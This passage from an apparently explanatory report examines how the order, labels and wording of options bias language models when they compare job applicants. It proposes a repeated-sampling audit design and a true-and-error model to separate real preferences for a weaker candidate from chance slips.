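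| Colours, Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Colours, Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |

All three models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, though they switched at different quality tiers. The boost described above therefore changes sign with the quality of the pair. Yin and colleagues suggest that models may compare each option with a baseline learned in training and overrate options above it, but they consider the question open.

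The switch makes pooled figures misleading. Llama 3 8B picked the first of two excellent résumés in 82% of comparisons and never picked the first of two weak ones, but its average across the four tiers was 43%, which looks almost unbiased. An auditor who measured the first-position boost on strong nurses' résumés and applied it to weak ones would correct in the wrong direction.

With three options, GPT-4o-mini at T = 1 chose the middle résumé between 82% and 92% of the time in the lower three tiers. Reversing a list of three leaves the middle applicant in the middle, so detecting this bias requires testing other orders as well.

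To separate ties from overturned preferences, the study defines three kinds of preference by the language model's choices at T = 0 and T = 1 when each order appears equally often. The last column expresses each kind in terms of the log-odds model.

| Preference | At T = 0 | At T = 1 | Margin and boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | The same option wins in both orders | That option wins more than half the calls | Margin larger than boost |
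| Fragile | The option in the favoured place wins | One option wins more than half the calls | Margin smaller than boost, but not zero |
| Indifferent | The option in the favoured place wins | Each option wins half the calls | Margin of zero |

At T = 0, fragile preferences and indifference look the same. Sampling at T = 1 can separate them because randomness sometimes outweighs the advantage of coming first, and does so more often in favour of the option the model prefers. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with two options worth 5 and 5.1 to the model, a bonus of 0.2 for coming first, and random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction. Without noise, the model always chooses the first option. With noise, it chooses the better option 87.5% of the time when that option comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, which averages to 62.5% across the two orders.

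They applied the test to one pair of colours per model and tier, twelve in all, with 600 calls each. At T = 0, position had determined at least 98% of the choices in every pair. At T = 1, the models preferred one colour to a statistically significant degree in eight of the twelve pairs. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average in twelve tests at the 5% level, so most of these preferences are probably real. Five of the eight were slight, with the model choosing the preferred colour in 54% to 56% of calls, compared with 61% to 65% in the other three. The models also showed a preference in five of twelve résumé pairs, the strongest of which was 66% to 34%.

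Some of these preferences may be stronger than they look. GPT-4o-mini picked the first colour 89% of the time in the second tier, and one of the two colours won 56% of calls overall. Together, these figures imply a margin of about 0.7, so that colour would win 66% of calls if position had no effect. The estimate is rough because the 89% comes from only 100 comparisons.

The results for the remaining four colour pairs don't establish indifference. With 600 calls, the uncertainty is about four percentage points either way, so a real preference of 52% to 48% could easily go undetected.

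These results are not direct evidence of dominance violations. In the paper, the "inferior" option is the one the model chooses less often. Neither wall colour is better on any stated criterion, and the résumés in a pair came from the same quality tier. The researchers also picked pairs in which neither option consistently won, so the near-total effect of position at T = 0 partly reflects this selection. Names also influenced the choices. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64% of direct comparisons.

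The models are also old. The later and larger Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern in a repeat of the colour test, with first-option shares of 91%, 16%, 4% and 2% from the top tier to the bottom, but it too is several generations behind the models now in use.

### How far newer models depend on order

Roy and colleagues come closer to testing dominance. They started with résumés that met every requirement of a job, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. This gave them pairs in which one candidate was known to be stronger. Four open-weight models compared the candidates in each pair in both orders at temperature zero, and could answer that the two were tied.

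All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models picked it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win, though some of the shortfall could be ties. Either way, the stronger candidate's success depended heavily on position, as in the "high in one only" pattern. The models also saw lists of four résumés in all 24 orders, and the strongest résumé did best in last place and worse the closer it was to the top.

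Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found a much smaller effect in the opposite direction in another group of models. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, to rank four applications for a job, for credit or for urgent medical care. Most calls ran at temperature zero with reasoning switched off, and the instructions allowed ties. They mainly wanted to find racial and gender bias, so they rotated names through the positions in a balanced design, which also let them measure the effect of position.

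The candidate listed first gained an average of 0.11 rank positions (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18), or one place in about one ranking in nine. The estimate for the largest demographic effect was about half as big, but it was unclear from the data which effect was larger.

When ties were allowed, the models always tied four applications that differed only in the name, or only in a detail such as a hobby. Vohra and Ravikiran left out a version that forbade ties, arguing that a forced ranking of identical files has to be arbitrary and that position would be the only systematic influence on it. A dominance test that requires an answer runs a similar risk if the model rates the two nurses equally. The 0.11 figure comes from other lists, in which the applications differed in quality and the models never tied them, so breaking ties between identical files can't explain it. The figure is an average,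 so it doesn't show how often the models ranked a weaker candidate above a stronger one.

These results don't establish a steady improvement since GPT-4o-mini, because Roy and colleagues also used recent models and found large effects. The studies differ in the models, the number of candidates, the gaps in quality between candidates and the measure used, and any of these could explain the different results.

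Training in reasoning may be one factor in how strongly order affects a model's choices. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between two gambles and sampled each version of the question ten times at T = 1. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same answers in both orders, while order strongly affected conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Comparisons between related open models pointed to training in mathematical reasoning as the main difference.

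A model can calculate a gamble's expected value, so it doesn't have to rely on position. It could similarly compare the nursing pair by counting years and certificates, but this would work less well for long prose résumés. Training on reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid relying on position. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the judge that picked the first answer more than 99% of the time, was trained on the outputs of a reasoning model.

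### Is the boost a fixed number?

A single boost per model is a simplification. *DIAL* cites findings that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. The switch between quality tiers is an example of this variation.

Using a single position offset matters less if the aim is to estimate preferences. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) adds one shared offset to comparisons on several features. When the researchers refitted the data with a separate offset for each feature, the offsets differed significantly, but the scores changed by a median of only 1% of their spread.

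The auditor can measure the boost for a single pair of nurses by making calls in both orders, without assuming anything about other pairs. Assumptions about other pairs matter when the auditor has only one order and uses a boost estimated elsewhere, or pools many pairs to save calls.

### Long lists of candidates

Hospitals may have far more than two applicants, and software can put all of them in one prompt. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) measured how models' accuracy changes as the number of options grows, using tasks with one correct answer. On 1,000 questions that required finding the right passage, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 95.3% correct with 5 options to 62.2% with 160, and Qwen3-30B fell from 99.3% to 91.2%. On a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4, a stronger model, scored 98.5% with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

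As the lists grew, the models chose more often from the top. The correct answers were spread evenly, so each fifth of the list should have received about 20% of the choices. With 160 diagnoses, Qwen3-30B made 46% of its choices from the first fifth, Phi-4-mini 69% and Llama-3.1-8B 81%. All three are small open models. GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell, but accuracy alone doesn't show where in the list its wrong choices were.

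The early options also had the lowest numbers, so a tendency to write small numbers might have explained the models' choices. Lin and colleagues tested this by reversing the numbering, so that the top options had the highest numbers. The choices were still concentrated near the top, so the main cause was the order of the options, not their numbers.

Prompt length alone didn't explain the errors either. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text changed accuracy by at most 8.5 percentage points, whereas Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the diagnosis task fell by 76 points when the list grew from 5 options to 160.

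Another experiment suggests how an early option can stay ahead of a better one listed later. The researchers left out the correct answer, found the wrong option that the model then scored highest, and inserted the correct answer at different places in a list of 80. The later the correct answer appeared, the less often it displaced the wrong option. If the same happens with applicants, the model could prefer a dominated nurse near the top of a long list to a better one near the bottom, even though it would choose correctly between the two alone.

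Two remedies each raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 20 percentage points on lists of 160 options. One combined the model's choices over several shuffled orders. The other split the list into small groups and sent each group's winner to the next round. Both need extra calls to the model, and avoiding those calls is the main appeal of a single long prompt. Asking the model to reason step by step also raised its accuracy but did little to reduce its preference for early options.

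### Labels that travel with the applicant

A prompt usually labels each applicant, for example "Candidate 1" or "Option A", and the model may favour a label as well as a position in the list. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, call the preference for a label token bias. They note that recruitment software can hardly avoid labels, since a model can't repeat an entire résumé to say whom it has chosen. Their tests on two real recruitment datasets supported their concern about both token bias and position bias.

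In the usual layout, the applicant who comes first is also Candidate 1, so the two effects add up and the auditor sees only the total. Suppose that the boost of 1.5 consists of 0.5 for coming first and 1.0 for the label "Candidate 1". With a margin of 1 at T = 1, the four possible layouts give these violation rates:

| | B is "Candidate 1" | B is "Candidate 2" |
|---|---|---|
| B comes first | 62% | 18% |
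| B comes second | 38% | 8% |

Swapping both place and label compares the 62% and 8% cells and measures the combined boost. Swapping the files while each applicant keeps the same label can mislead an auditor. Suppose B is always "Candidate 1", that label carries a boost of 3, and place has no effect. A model with a margin of 1 then chooses B in 88% of calls in both orders. This looks like a stable preference for the weaker nurse, although the model leans toward the stronger one.

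In the reversed-index experiment, an option's position mattered more than its label in long numbered lists, but this may not hold for two applicants called A and B. Du and Liu cite research in which many models favoured answers with labels such as "A" regardless of which answer was correct, apparently because of biases learned in training.

They also describe a problem with reading the margin from token probabilities. A model trained to converse may open its reply with "I believe the answer is", and the label with the highest probability at the first token often differs from the one the model then names. Answers read from the full text are much more stable when the options change order. A margin taken from the first token could therefore exaggerate the effect of order or have the wrong sign.

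The position and label of the correct option can together affect a model's accuracy on multiple-choice exams. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, rearranged the options so that the correct answer was always A, then always B, and so on. The accuracy of nine open models, now old, varied by 4 to 13.5 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions from many subjects. Llama-3.1 405B scored 75% and the 70B version 63% in one arrangement, but they scored 70.5% and 69.5% in another.

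For all but one of the models, changing the random seed at a temperature of 0.7 hardly affected accuracy, although many individual answers changed. Random errors in both directions largely cancel out over a large set of questions. A preference for a position or label pushes every answer in the same direction, so adding more questions doesn't remove it.

### Criteria, examples and earlier applicants

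Scoring each nurse in a separate call removes the order of the applicants, but the parts of the prompt are still in an order. The prompt may list the possible scores, the criteria and some worked examples before the applicant's file.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models score single texts on a five-point scale while they rotated the order in which the prompt described the five scores. Without position bias, each place in the list would receive 20% of the choices. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges' scores also shift when the scale runs in a different order or uses letters or Roman numerals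 instead of ordinary numbers.

When Xu and colleagues ranked several answers to the same prompt, changing the order of the score descriptions changed which answer ranked first in 15% to 41% of prompts. A bias that raised every score equally would not have changed the ranking. Some of those answers were probably close in quality, and none of the sets consisted of dominance pairs.

When a prompt asked for several scores at once, such as a story's coherence, empathy and surprise, changing the order of the criteria also changed the scores significantly.

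If listing experience first only makes it count for more, it can't produce a violation in the nursing pair, because A beats or ties B under every set of non-negative weights. A violation requires something else, such as a shift that affects the two files differently, which can happen when the nurses are scored under different orders of criteria. Suppose A deserves 70 and B deserves 68, and one order adds four points. If the software shuffles the criteria for each file and only B's file gets that order, B wins by 72 to 70.

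Averaging over several orders reduces the effect of order. Xu and colleagues varied the order of the score descriptions and found that averaging over three orders improved agreement with human ratings about two-thirds as much as averaging over ten, and averaging over five about 85% as much. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. The benefit of averaging was clearest for strongly biased models.

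Evidence on worked examples is less direct. Du and Liu cite a study by Cobbina and Zhou in which predictions and accuracy changed drastically with the position of the examples, the system instruction and the user's message. The study measured accuracy in general, so it gives no violation rate for dominance pairs.

When a system reviews many files in one conversation, earlier applicants may also influence how it treats later ones. The closest evidence is the experiment in which a correct answer inserted late in a list failed to displace an earlier favourite, but the model in that experiment saw all the options before it chose. An audit that uses a fresh context for every call excludes any such influence. If the hospital's own system assesses successive nurses in the same conversation, the audit's violation rate may not apply to it.

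## How to design a repeated-sampling test

An auditor has to repeat the prompt and vary its order, labels and wording to find out whether a model stably prefers the weaker nurse, B. Each step in the table addresses one alternative explanation for a choice of B.

| Step | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Build pairs with gaps from slight to obvious | The model can barely tell the two files apart |
| Start every call in a fresh context | Earlier applicants influenced the answer |
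| Repeat each prompt | The model slipped |
| Show both orders equally often | B gained from its place in the prompt |
| Assign labels at random | B gained from its label |
| Use several wordings | One phrase happened to favour B |
| Interleave all versions over time | The model or server changed during the test |
| Record refusals and unreadable answers | The result depends on which calls the auditor dropped |
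| Fix the analysis in advance | The auditor chose the analysis after seeing the answers |

### Pairs from slight to obvious

The auditor sets the gap between the two files but has to measure the margin, which is the model's response to that gap. To cover a range of margins, the auditor can keep A at six years, two certificates and references of 4, and weaken B step by step.

| Pair | B's experience | B's certificates | B's references | Purpose |
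|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 6 | 2 | 4 | Control |
| Slight | 5 | 2 | 4 | Test |
| Clear | 4 | 1 | 4 | Test |
| Obvious | 0 | 0 | 1 | Control |

Weakening B is safer than strengthening A, because an applicant with 25 years of experience might look overqualified. Each row needs many pairs with different details, since extra calls about one pair provide little information about others. Huang (2026) made 1.35 million calls to ten models in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* but based the error margins on the number of dilemmas, at most 18.

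The range of gaps matters because position bias shows most when the options are close. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports this for economic choices, and Huang found the same with moral dilemmas. A model can therefore look unbiased simply because the test cases were easy for it. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning off, showed little bias even though it was nearly undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash also showed little bias on average, but it was nearly undecided on only three, and Huang's fitted model estimated that it had large hidden biases.

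The files also need checking. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates and wrote each one's résumé in five styles. An automatic check for missing or added facts rejected five of the 510 versions. They also ran a simple program that counts the listed skills, tasks and years, and it ranked every pair correctly, as it should if the files contain the intended difference.

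### Making the calls

Each call should contain only the prompt under test. Huang sent every question as a single request with no conversation history. In an earlier round, a client program had added its own text, and Gemini 3 Flash's positions on the dilemmas differed by an average of 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1. An auditor who wants to know how a hospital's software behaves should instead make the calls through that software, including any text it adds.

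Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) provide a template in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They showed models every pair of items in both orders and in each of four wordings, with randomly assigned identifiers, and sampled each version repeatedly. Ten samples per version would take 80 calls per pair.

Showing each order equally often is better than shuffling at random. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) shows that random shuffling adds noise, whereas a balanced design cancels the main effect of position. For example, the model with a margin of 1 and a boost of 1.5 picks B in 62% of calls when B comes first and 8% when B comes second. In about one in eight tests of 20 shuffled calls, B comes first at least 13 times. If B comes first 13 times, the expected violation rate is 43%, compared with 35% in a balanced test.

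More calls don't make up for a comparison that the test design leaves out. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that multiplying the number of comparisons by 26 in an unpaired design gave no information about the size of a judge's bias, while in a paired design the information kept growing with more comparisons.

Labels need to be randomised separately from the order of the options. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study in which a preference for the label "A" across 43 models persisted when the option order was random. For each call, the auditor can draw two neutral codes at random and record which nurse got which code.

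Different wordings must express the same question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the reasoning level and the scoring method constant. "Which applicant is stronger?" and "Which applicant is better qualified?" are probably the same question, but "Which applicant deserves a chance?" is a different one. Repeating one wording can't replace using several. As *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out, a model that always gives the same answer to a fixed prompt gets a perfect reliability score on repeats, however much its answer depends on the phrasing.

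Interleaving means mixing all the versions throughout the test instead of finishing one before starting the next. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another, although both runs tested the same condition on the same day. If an auditor had shown B first in one run and second in the other, this difference would have looked like an order effect.

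A model's answers can shift little over time. Huang resent identical prompts after three days to four weeks, and the new answers matched the originals in 97.5% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Even Luna's average position barely moved, so most of its changed answers were probably sampling noise.

Refusals and unreadable answers belong in the results. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts them as a separate outcome and reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave invalid answers in 82% of calls on one set of questions. If a model picks A in 60 calls, picks the dominated option B in 10 and refuses in 30, the violation rate is 10%. Dropping the refusals raises it to 14%.

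An answer can also contradict itself. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) found that models occasionally named one person in the decision line and argued for the other in the explanation. The study used a second model to extract a final decision. An auditor interested in rationales should count these contradictions before resolving them.

Finally, the auditor should write down the exclusions, the main measure and the cut-off before making any calls. Afterwards, the auditor may be tempted to keep only pairs on which the model gave the same answer in both orders. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that this filter roughly tripled an estimate of judges' favouritism toward related models, and warns that it selects cases by their outcome. With the 62% and 8% rates above, the filter would cut B's share of choices from 35% to 12%. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time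 Selection* (2026) instead picks a winner at random when the two orders disagree, which would bring the expected share back to 35%.

### Flipping every irrelevant factor

In a question such as "Should we hire B? Answer yes or no", a favourable verdict, the word "yes" and the first place in the list of answers all go together. Any of them could be the reason for a "yes". Huang separates them by flipping one factor at a time and balancing the others. If p₊ is the probability of a choice when the factor favours it and p₋ is the probability when the factor works against it, then:

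stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

In this example, the outcome is the choice of A and the factor is order. The model with a margin of 1 and a boost of 1.5 picks A in 92% of calls when A comes first and 38% when A comes second. Its stance is 0.30, a moderate lean toward A, and its bias is 0.54. The stance would be negative if the model had a stable preference for B.

A crossed test of the nurses could combine two orders, two label assignments and two questions ("Which applicant should we hire?" and "Which applicant should we turn away?") to make eight prompts. A model that stably prefers nurse B should name B when asked whom to hire and A when asked whom to turn away. A model that favours a label names that label in answer to both questions.

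Balancing removes only the factors that the auditor flips, and the size of the remaining bias can depend on how the flip is worded. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, had a total bias of −0.91 out of a possible 1, with 0.70 due to attachment to the word "no" and 0.21 due to position. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it showed a bias of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict. When Huang reversed the whole question instead of one verb, that bias shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

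### Four controls

Repeating an identical prompt shows how often a model's answer changes by chance. Swapping the order of the nurses can't show this on its own, because it mixes noise with any effect of position. If order has no effect and a model picks B with probability p, two calls give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. In *Who Judges Matters*, swapping the order reversed 79% of Gemma's verdicts, which is too many for noise alone to explain. It reversed 42% of Qwen's, which could be due to noise, position or both.

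In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), repeating 493 identical requests changed the winner in 1.4% of cases, while swapping the order changed it in 8.8% of cases in one study and 8.5% in another. The average position bias in the second study was only 0.003 on the probability scale, so position changed individual answers in both directions and the changes nearly cancelled out. Similarly, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found a modest average preference for the first answer, but only 65% of verdicts stayed the same after a swap.

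A test with identical options isolates the effects of position and labels. If the model must choose between two identical files, the margin is zero, and a boost of 1.5 for the first file makes the model choose it in 82% of calls at T = 1. The auditor should tally these answers by label as well as by position, because a model that always picks the same letter can look neutral in a balanced test, as *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) explains. The boost measured here may not apply to other pairs, since position effects vary with the quality of the options.

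To estimate the error floor, the auditor mixes obvious pairs in among the test pairs, runs them with the same settings, wordings, orders and labels, and measures how often the model picks B. If the model picks B in 6 of 400 calls on obvious pairs, the error floor is 1.5%. That figure includes slips, misread labels and mistakes in extracting the answer.

The error floor doesn't capture all the randomness on harder pairs. A model with a margin of 0.5 in favor of A still picks B in 38% of calls at T = 1. A rate above the floor is therefore not evidence of a preference for B without the results from both orders.

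The auditor can check what the test is able to detect by planting differences in some of the calls. For example, the auditor might add "This ward prefers applicants with fewer certificates" to a random 10% of calls on pairs where B has fewer certificates, then run the analysis without marking those calls. If the analysis finds nothing unusual, then a lack of violations in the real data doesn't rule out a 10% violation rate.

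The instruction may fail, so the auditor should check that it changes the answers. Feng and colleagues moved Qwen's tied votes toward the second option by adding a clause that favoured it, but an earlier intervention missed its pre-set criterion. Simulated answers avoid this problem but test only the analysis. Chawla and colleagues simulated models with known numbers of preference orderings. Their method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

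### Forcing a choice or allowing a tie

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* lets a judge answer "no preference" because forcing a choice between equal options adds noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) says that forced choice can also create false certainty when the real difference is too small for the judge to detect.

Chawla and colleagues force a choice but allow for random picking in their model. With probability α the model flips a fair coin, and otherwise it follows its preference:

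P(B) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(margin))

With a margin of 3 and no coin flips, the violation rate is 4.7%. If 20% of choices are coin flips (α = 0.2), the rate rises to 13.8%, although the underlying preference for A is just as strong.

Allowing ties can reveal whether indifference lies behind the violations. Suppose two models each pick B in 30 of 100 forced calls:

| Answers when ties are allowed | A | B | Tie |
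|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| Second model | 60 | 28 | 12 |

The first model probably picked B mostly because it had no clear preference. Indifference explains little of the second model's behaviour.

If ties are allowed, a model with a slight lean toward B may answer "tie" every time, which hides the lean. The order of the options can also affect whether a model abstains. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), moving the answer options made 7.8% of questions switch between an abstention and an answer, although the overall abstention rate hardly changed. Running the same pairs with and without a tie option avoids relying on either format.

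A tied vote doesn't mean that the model is indifferent. Feng and colleagues gave Qwen each comparison four times, twice in each order. At temperature zero, the votes split evenly between the candidates in 929 cases, and in 905 of those Qwen chose whichever candidate was listed first every time.

### Scoring each applicant separately

Having the model score one nurse at a time prevents the order of the pair from affecting the scores. Chen and Xiao score each résumé in a separate call and then compare the numbers. But with their most accurate model, rewriting the résumés in another style without changing the facts still changed 30% of decisions, so separate scoring doesn't remove the effect of presentation.

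Noise in the scores also remains, and coarse scores can hide a real difference. A model that uses only multiples of five may give both nurses 85. Chen and Xiao treat this as a failure because they require the stronger candidate to score strictly higher, but a dominance audit should record it as a tie.

Pairwise choice is often more sensitive than separate scoring. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates how reliably a single judge could rank systems if it had unlimited questions. The estimate was 0.99 out of 1 for pairwise choice with balanced orders, compared with 0.60 to 0.80 for separate scores. But the first option gained an average of 8.6 percentage points from its position, so balanced orders are needed to remove that shift.

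*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) also found preferences in pairwise comparisons of speech that were weak or absent in separate scores. Pairwise comparison could be more sensitive, or forcing a choice could create false certainty. For the nurses' files, comparing the two formats helps locate the problem. If A consistently scores higher on its own but the model picks B over A in both orders, the error may come from the comparison itself. If B also scores higher on its own over many calls, the model probably overvalues B relative to A.

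### Splitting the variation

Once the calls are complete, the auditor can divide the disagreement among answers by its source. Feng and colleagues start with the probability that two randomly chosen calls disagree, then split it into parts due to repeated calls, order, wording and interactions between them. If the test uses more than one pair of nurses, differences between the pairs add another part.

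Here are invented violation rates for two pairs, two wordings and two orders:

| Pair and wording | B first | B second |
|---|---|---|
| Slight gap, wording 1 | 65% | 35% |
| Slight gap, wording 2 | 55% | 25% |
| Clear gap, wording 1 | 45% | 15% |
| Clear gap, wording 2 | 35% | 5% |

The average violation rate is 35%, so two random calls disagree with probability 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 45.5%. The repeat part is the average of 2p(1 − p) over the eight cells, where p is the cell's violation rate. The part for each other factor is the average of 2(p − 0.35)² over its two levels, where p is now the violation rate at that level. The violation rate averages 50% with B first and 20% with B second, so the order part is 2 × 0.15² = 4.5%.

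| Source | Contribution to disagreement | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | 38.5 points | 84.6% |
| Order | 4.5 points | 9.9% |
| Pair | 2.0 points | 4.4% |
| Wording | 0.5 points | 1.1% |

This example has no interactions because changing the order adds 30 points in every row. Real data usually has some, for instance when a model favours the first of two strong applicants but the second of two weak ones.

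Order accounts for only a tenth of the variation in answers, even though it changes the violation rate from 20% to 50%. Its share is small because single yes-or-no answers vary so much that differences between repeated calls tend to make up most of the variation. Splitting the variation by source can't replace reporting the violation rate, because a model that picked B in every call would have no variation to split.

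Too few repeats make wording look more important than it is, because two wordings with the same true rate will give different counts by chance. Feng and colleagues show that the wording part is too large on average by:

(K − 1) × repeat part / (2KR)

Here K is the number of wordings and R is the number of calls for each wording and order. With K = 2 and R = 5, the excess in the nursing example is 1.9 points, nearly four times the true wording part of 0.5. The correction subtracts an estimate of this excess. Applying it reversed which of two models ranked as more sensitive to wording.

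The correction was checked on exact repeats of prompts, labelled as if they were different wordings. The uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005, close to the true value of zero.

The correction also showed a side effect of low temperature. When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, the repeat part fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but the corrected wording part rose from 0.011 to 0.054 because weak leanings that differed between wordings became fixed answers. The uncorrected wording figure stayed at about 0.055, which hid this rise.

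### Consistency within a run and between runs

With three or more applicants, a model can contradict itself within a single run by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Pokharel and colleagues measure how often these circular triads occur with a coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − (circular triads / maximum possible number)

Kendall's τ measures how closely the rankings from two runs agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

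One measure can be high while the other is low. A program that shuffles the applicants into a new order for each run never contradicts itself within a run, but its rankings differ between runs. In records of 698 families seeking homelessness services, Qwen2.5-7B had a lower ζ than Llama-3-8B (0.79 against 0.87) but a higher τ (0.93 against 0.88). Both models were small. The two runs also sampled different comparisons, so τ reflects that difference as well as repeat noise.

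Pokharel and colleagues recommend first comparing every pair in a small group. They conclude that more data can't fix a low ζ, but that more comparisons are needed when ζ is high and τ is low. The first conclusion is too strong if the contradictions come from single noisy calls, because repeating each comparison in both orders could remove some of those contradictions.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise could explain such contradictions in their own data. If the choices came from one ranking plus random noise, and A usually beat B and B usually beat C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beat B or B beat C, whichever happened more often. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices broke this rule more than noise allowed, even when the wording and order were fixed.

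For a dominance test, the auditor can build a chain in which A dominates B and B dominates C. Any circular triad among the three then contains at least one violation. But a model that always ranks them C, B, A violates dominance in every pair and still has perfect ζ and τ, so the auditor also needs to check the choices against the known order.

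## Estimating how many violations are real

Suppose a language model picks the weaker nurse, B, in 25% of calls across 100 dominance pairs. It may truly prefer B on 25 pairs and never choose by mistake, or it may prefer the stronger nurse, A, on all 100 and choose B by mistake a quarter of the time. Psychologists face the same ambiguity when people choose inconsistently. One of their methods, the true-and-error model, uses repeated answers to estimate separately how often people truly prefer an option and how often they choose by mistake.

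### Two answers to the same problem

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has developed this model in papers since 2004. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) apply it to dominance in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*. They assume that a person keeps the same true preference throughout a block of questions but sometimes gives the other answer by mistake. Each person answers the same problem twice, with other problems in between.

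Let p be the share of people who truly prefer the dominated option, B, and let e be the chance of a slip on any one answer. If slips are independent, the possible pairs of answers have these probabilities:

P(A, then A) = (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²

P(A, then B) = P(B, then A) = e(1 − e)

P(B, then B) = (1 − p)e² + p(1 − e)²

People who prefer A answer B twice only if they slip twice, while people who prefer B do so if they never slip. A reversal takes exactly one slip whichever option the person prefers, so p drops out of the middle line and reversals measure the error rate alone:

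reversal rate = 2e(1 − e)

violation rate = (1 − p)e + p(1 − e)

Solving these gives:

e = (1 − √(1 − 2 × reversal rate)) / 2

p = (violation rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 100 people violate dominance in 25% of their answers and reverse themselves 20% of the time, the error rate is (1 − √0.6)/2 = 0.113. The share who truly prefer B is (0.25 − 0.113)/0.775, or about 18%. The table compares their answers with the two extreme explanations, which also give a 25% violation rate.

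| | A both times | One of each | B both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A and slips 25% of the time | 56 | 38 | 6 |
| 25 people prefer B and nobody slips | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| The example | 65 | 20 | 15 |

Too many people repeat the violation for slips to explain everything, and too many reverse themselves for every violation to be real.

The model can also fail, because it requires both kinds of reversal to be equally common. It would not fit the data if 20 people had switched from B to A and only 5 from A to B.

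Birnbaum and Bahra use two invented people to show why the violation rate alone can mislead. Each person answers two similar dominance problems in each of 20 blocks. Jane violates dominance in 13 of 40 answers and Joe in 12. In nine blocks, Jane violates dominance on only one of the two problems, which implies an error rate of 0.34. At that rate, she should err on both problems in about two blocks. She violates dominance on both in exactly two, so errors can account for all her violations. Joe violates dominance on only one problem in four blocks, which implies an error rate of 0.11. At that rate, he should almost never err on both problems, yet he violates dominance on both in four blocks. His violations look real in about 24% of blocks, although he has fewer in total than Jane.

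### When one kind of slip is more common

These formulas assume that people who prefer B slip as often as people who prefer A, which may be wrong. Someone who follows a careless rule might often notice the better option at the last moment and choose it, while someone who has compared the options properly might rarely choose the worse one by accident.

A more general version therefore has two error rates. People who prefer A answer B with probability e, and people who prefer B answer A with probability f:

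violation rate = (1 − p)e + p(1 − f)

reversal rate = 2[(1 − p)e(1 − e) + pf(1 − f)]

There are now three unknowns and only two equations, so many solutions fit the same answers. Each row of this table reproduces the example exactly:

| True preference for B (p) | Slips to B (e) | Slips to A (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12.6% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 10.2% | 15.8% |
| 35% | 3.3% | 34.7% |

Every value of p from about 13% to 42% has such a solution. There is no such solution for p = 0, because if everyone preferred A, about 6 people, not 15, would choose B twice. Two answers per person can therefore show that some violations are real, but not how many. A third answer from each person would in principle be enough to find all three unknowns.

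### Human violations that survive the correction

Birnbaum and Bahra used the model on 102 undergraduates, who chose between urns of 100 tickets in two sessions a week apart. This was one of their two dominance problems:

| | Better gamble | Worse gamble |
|---|---|---|
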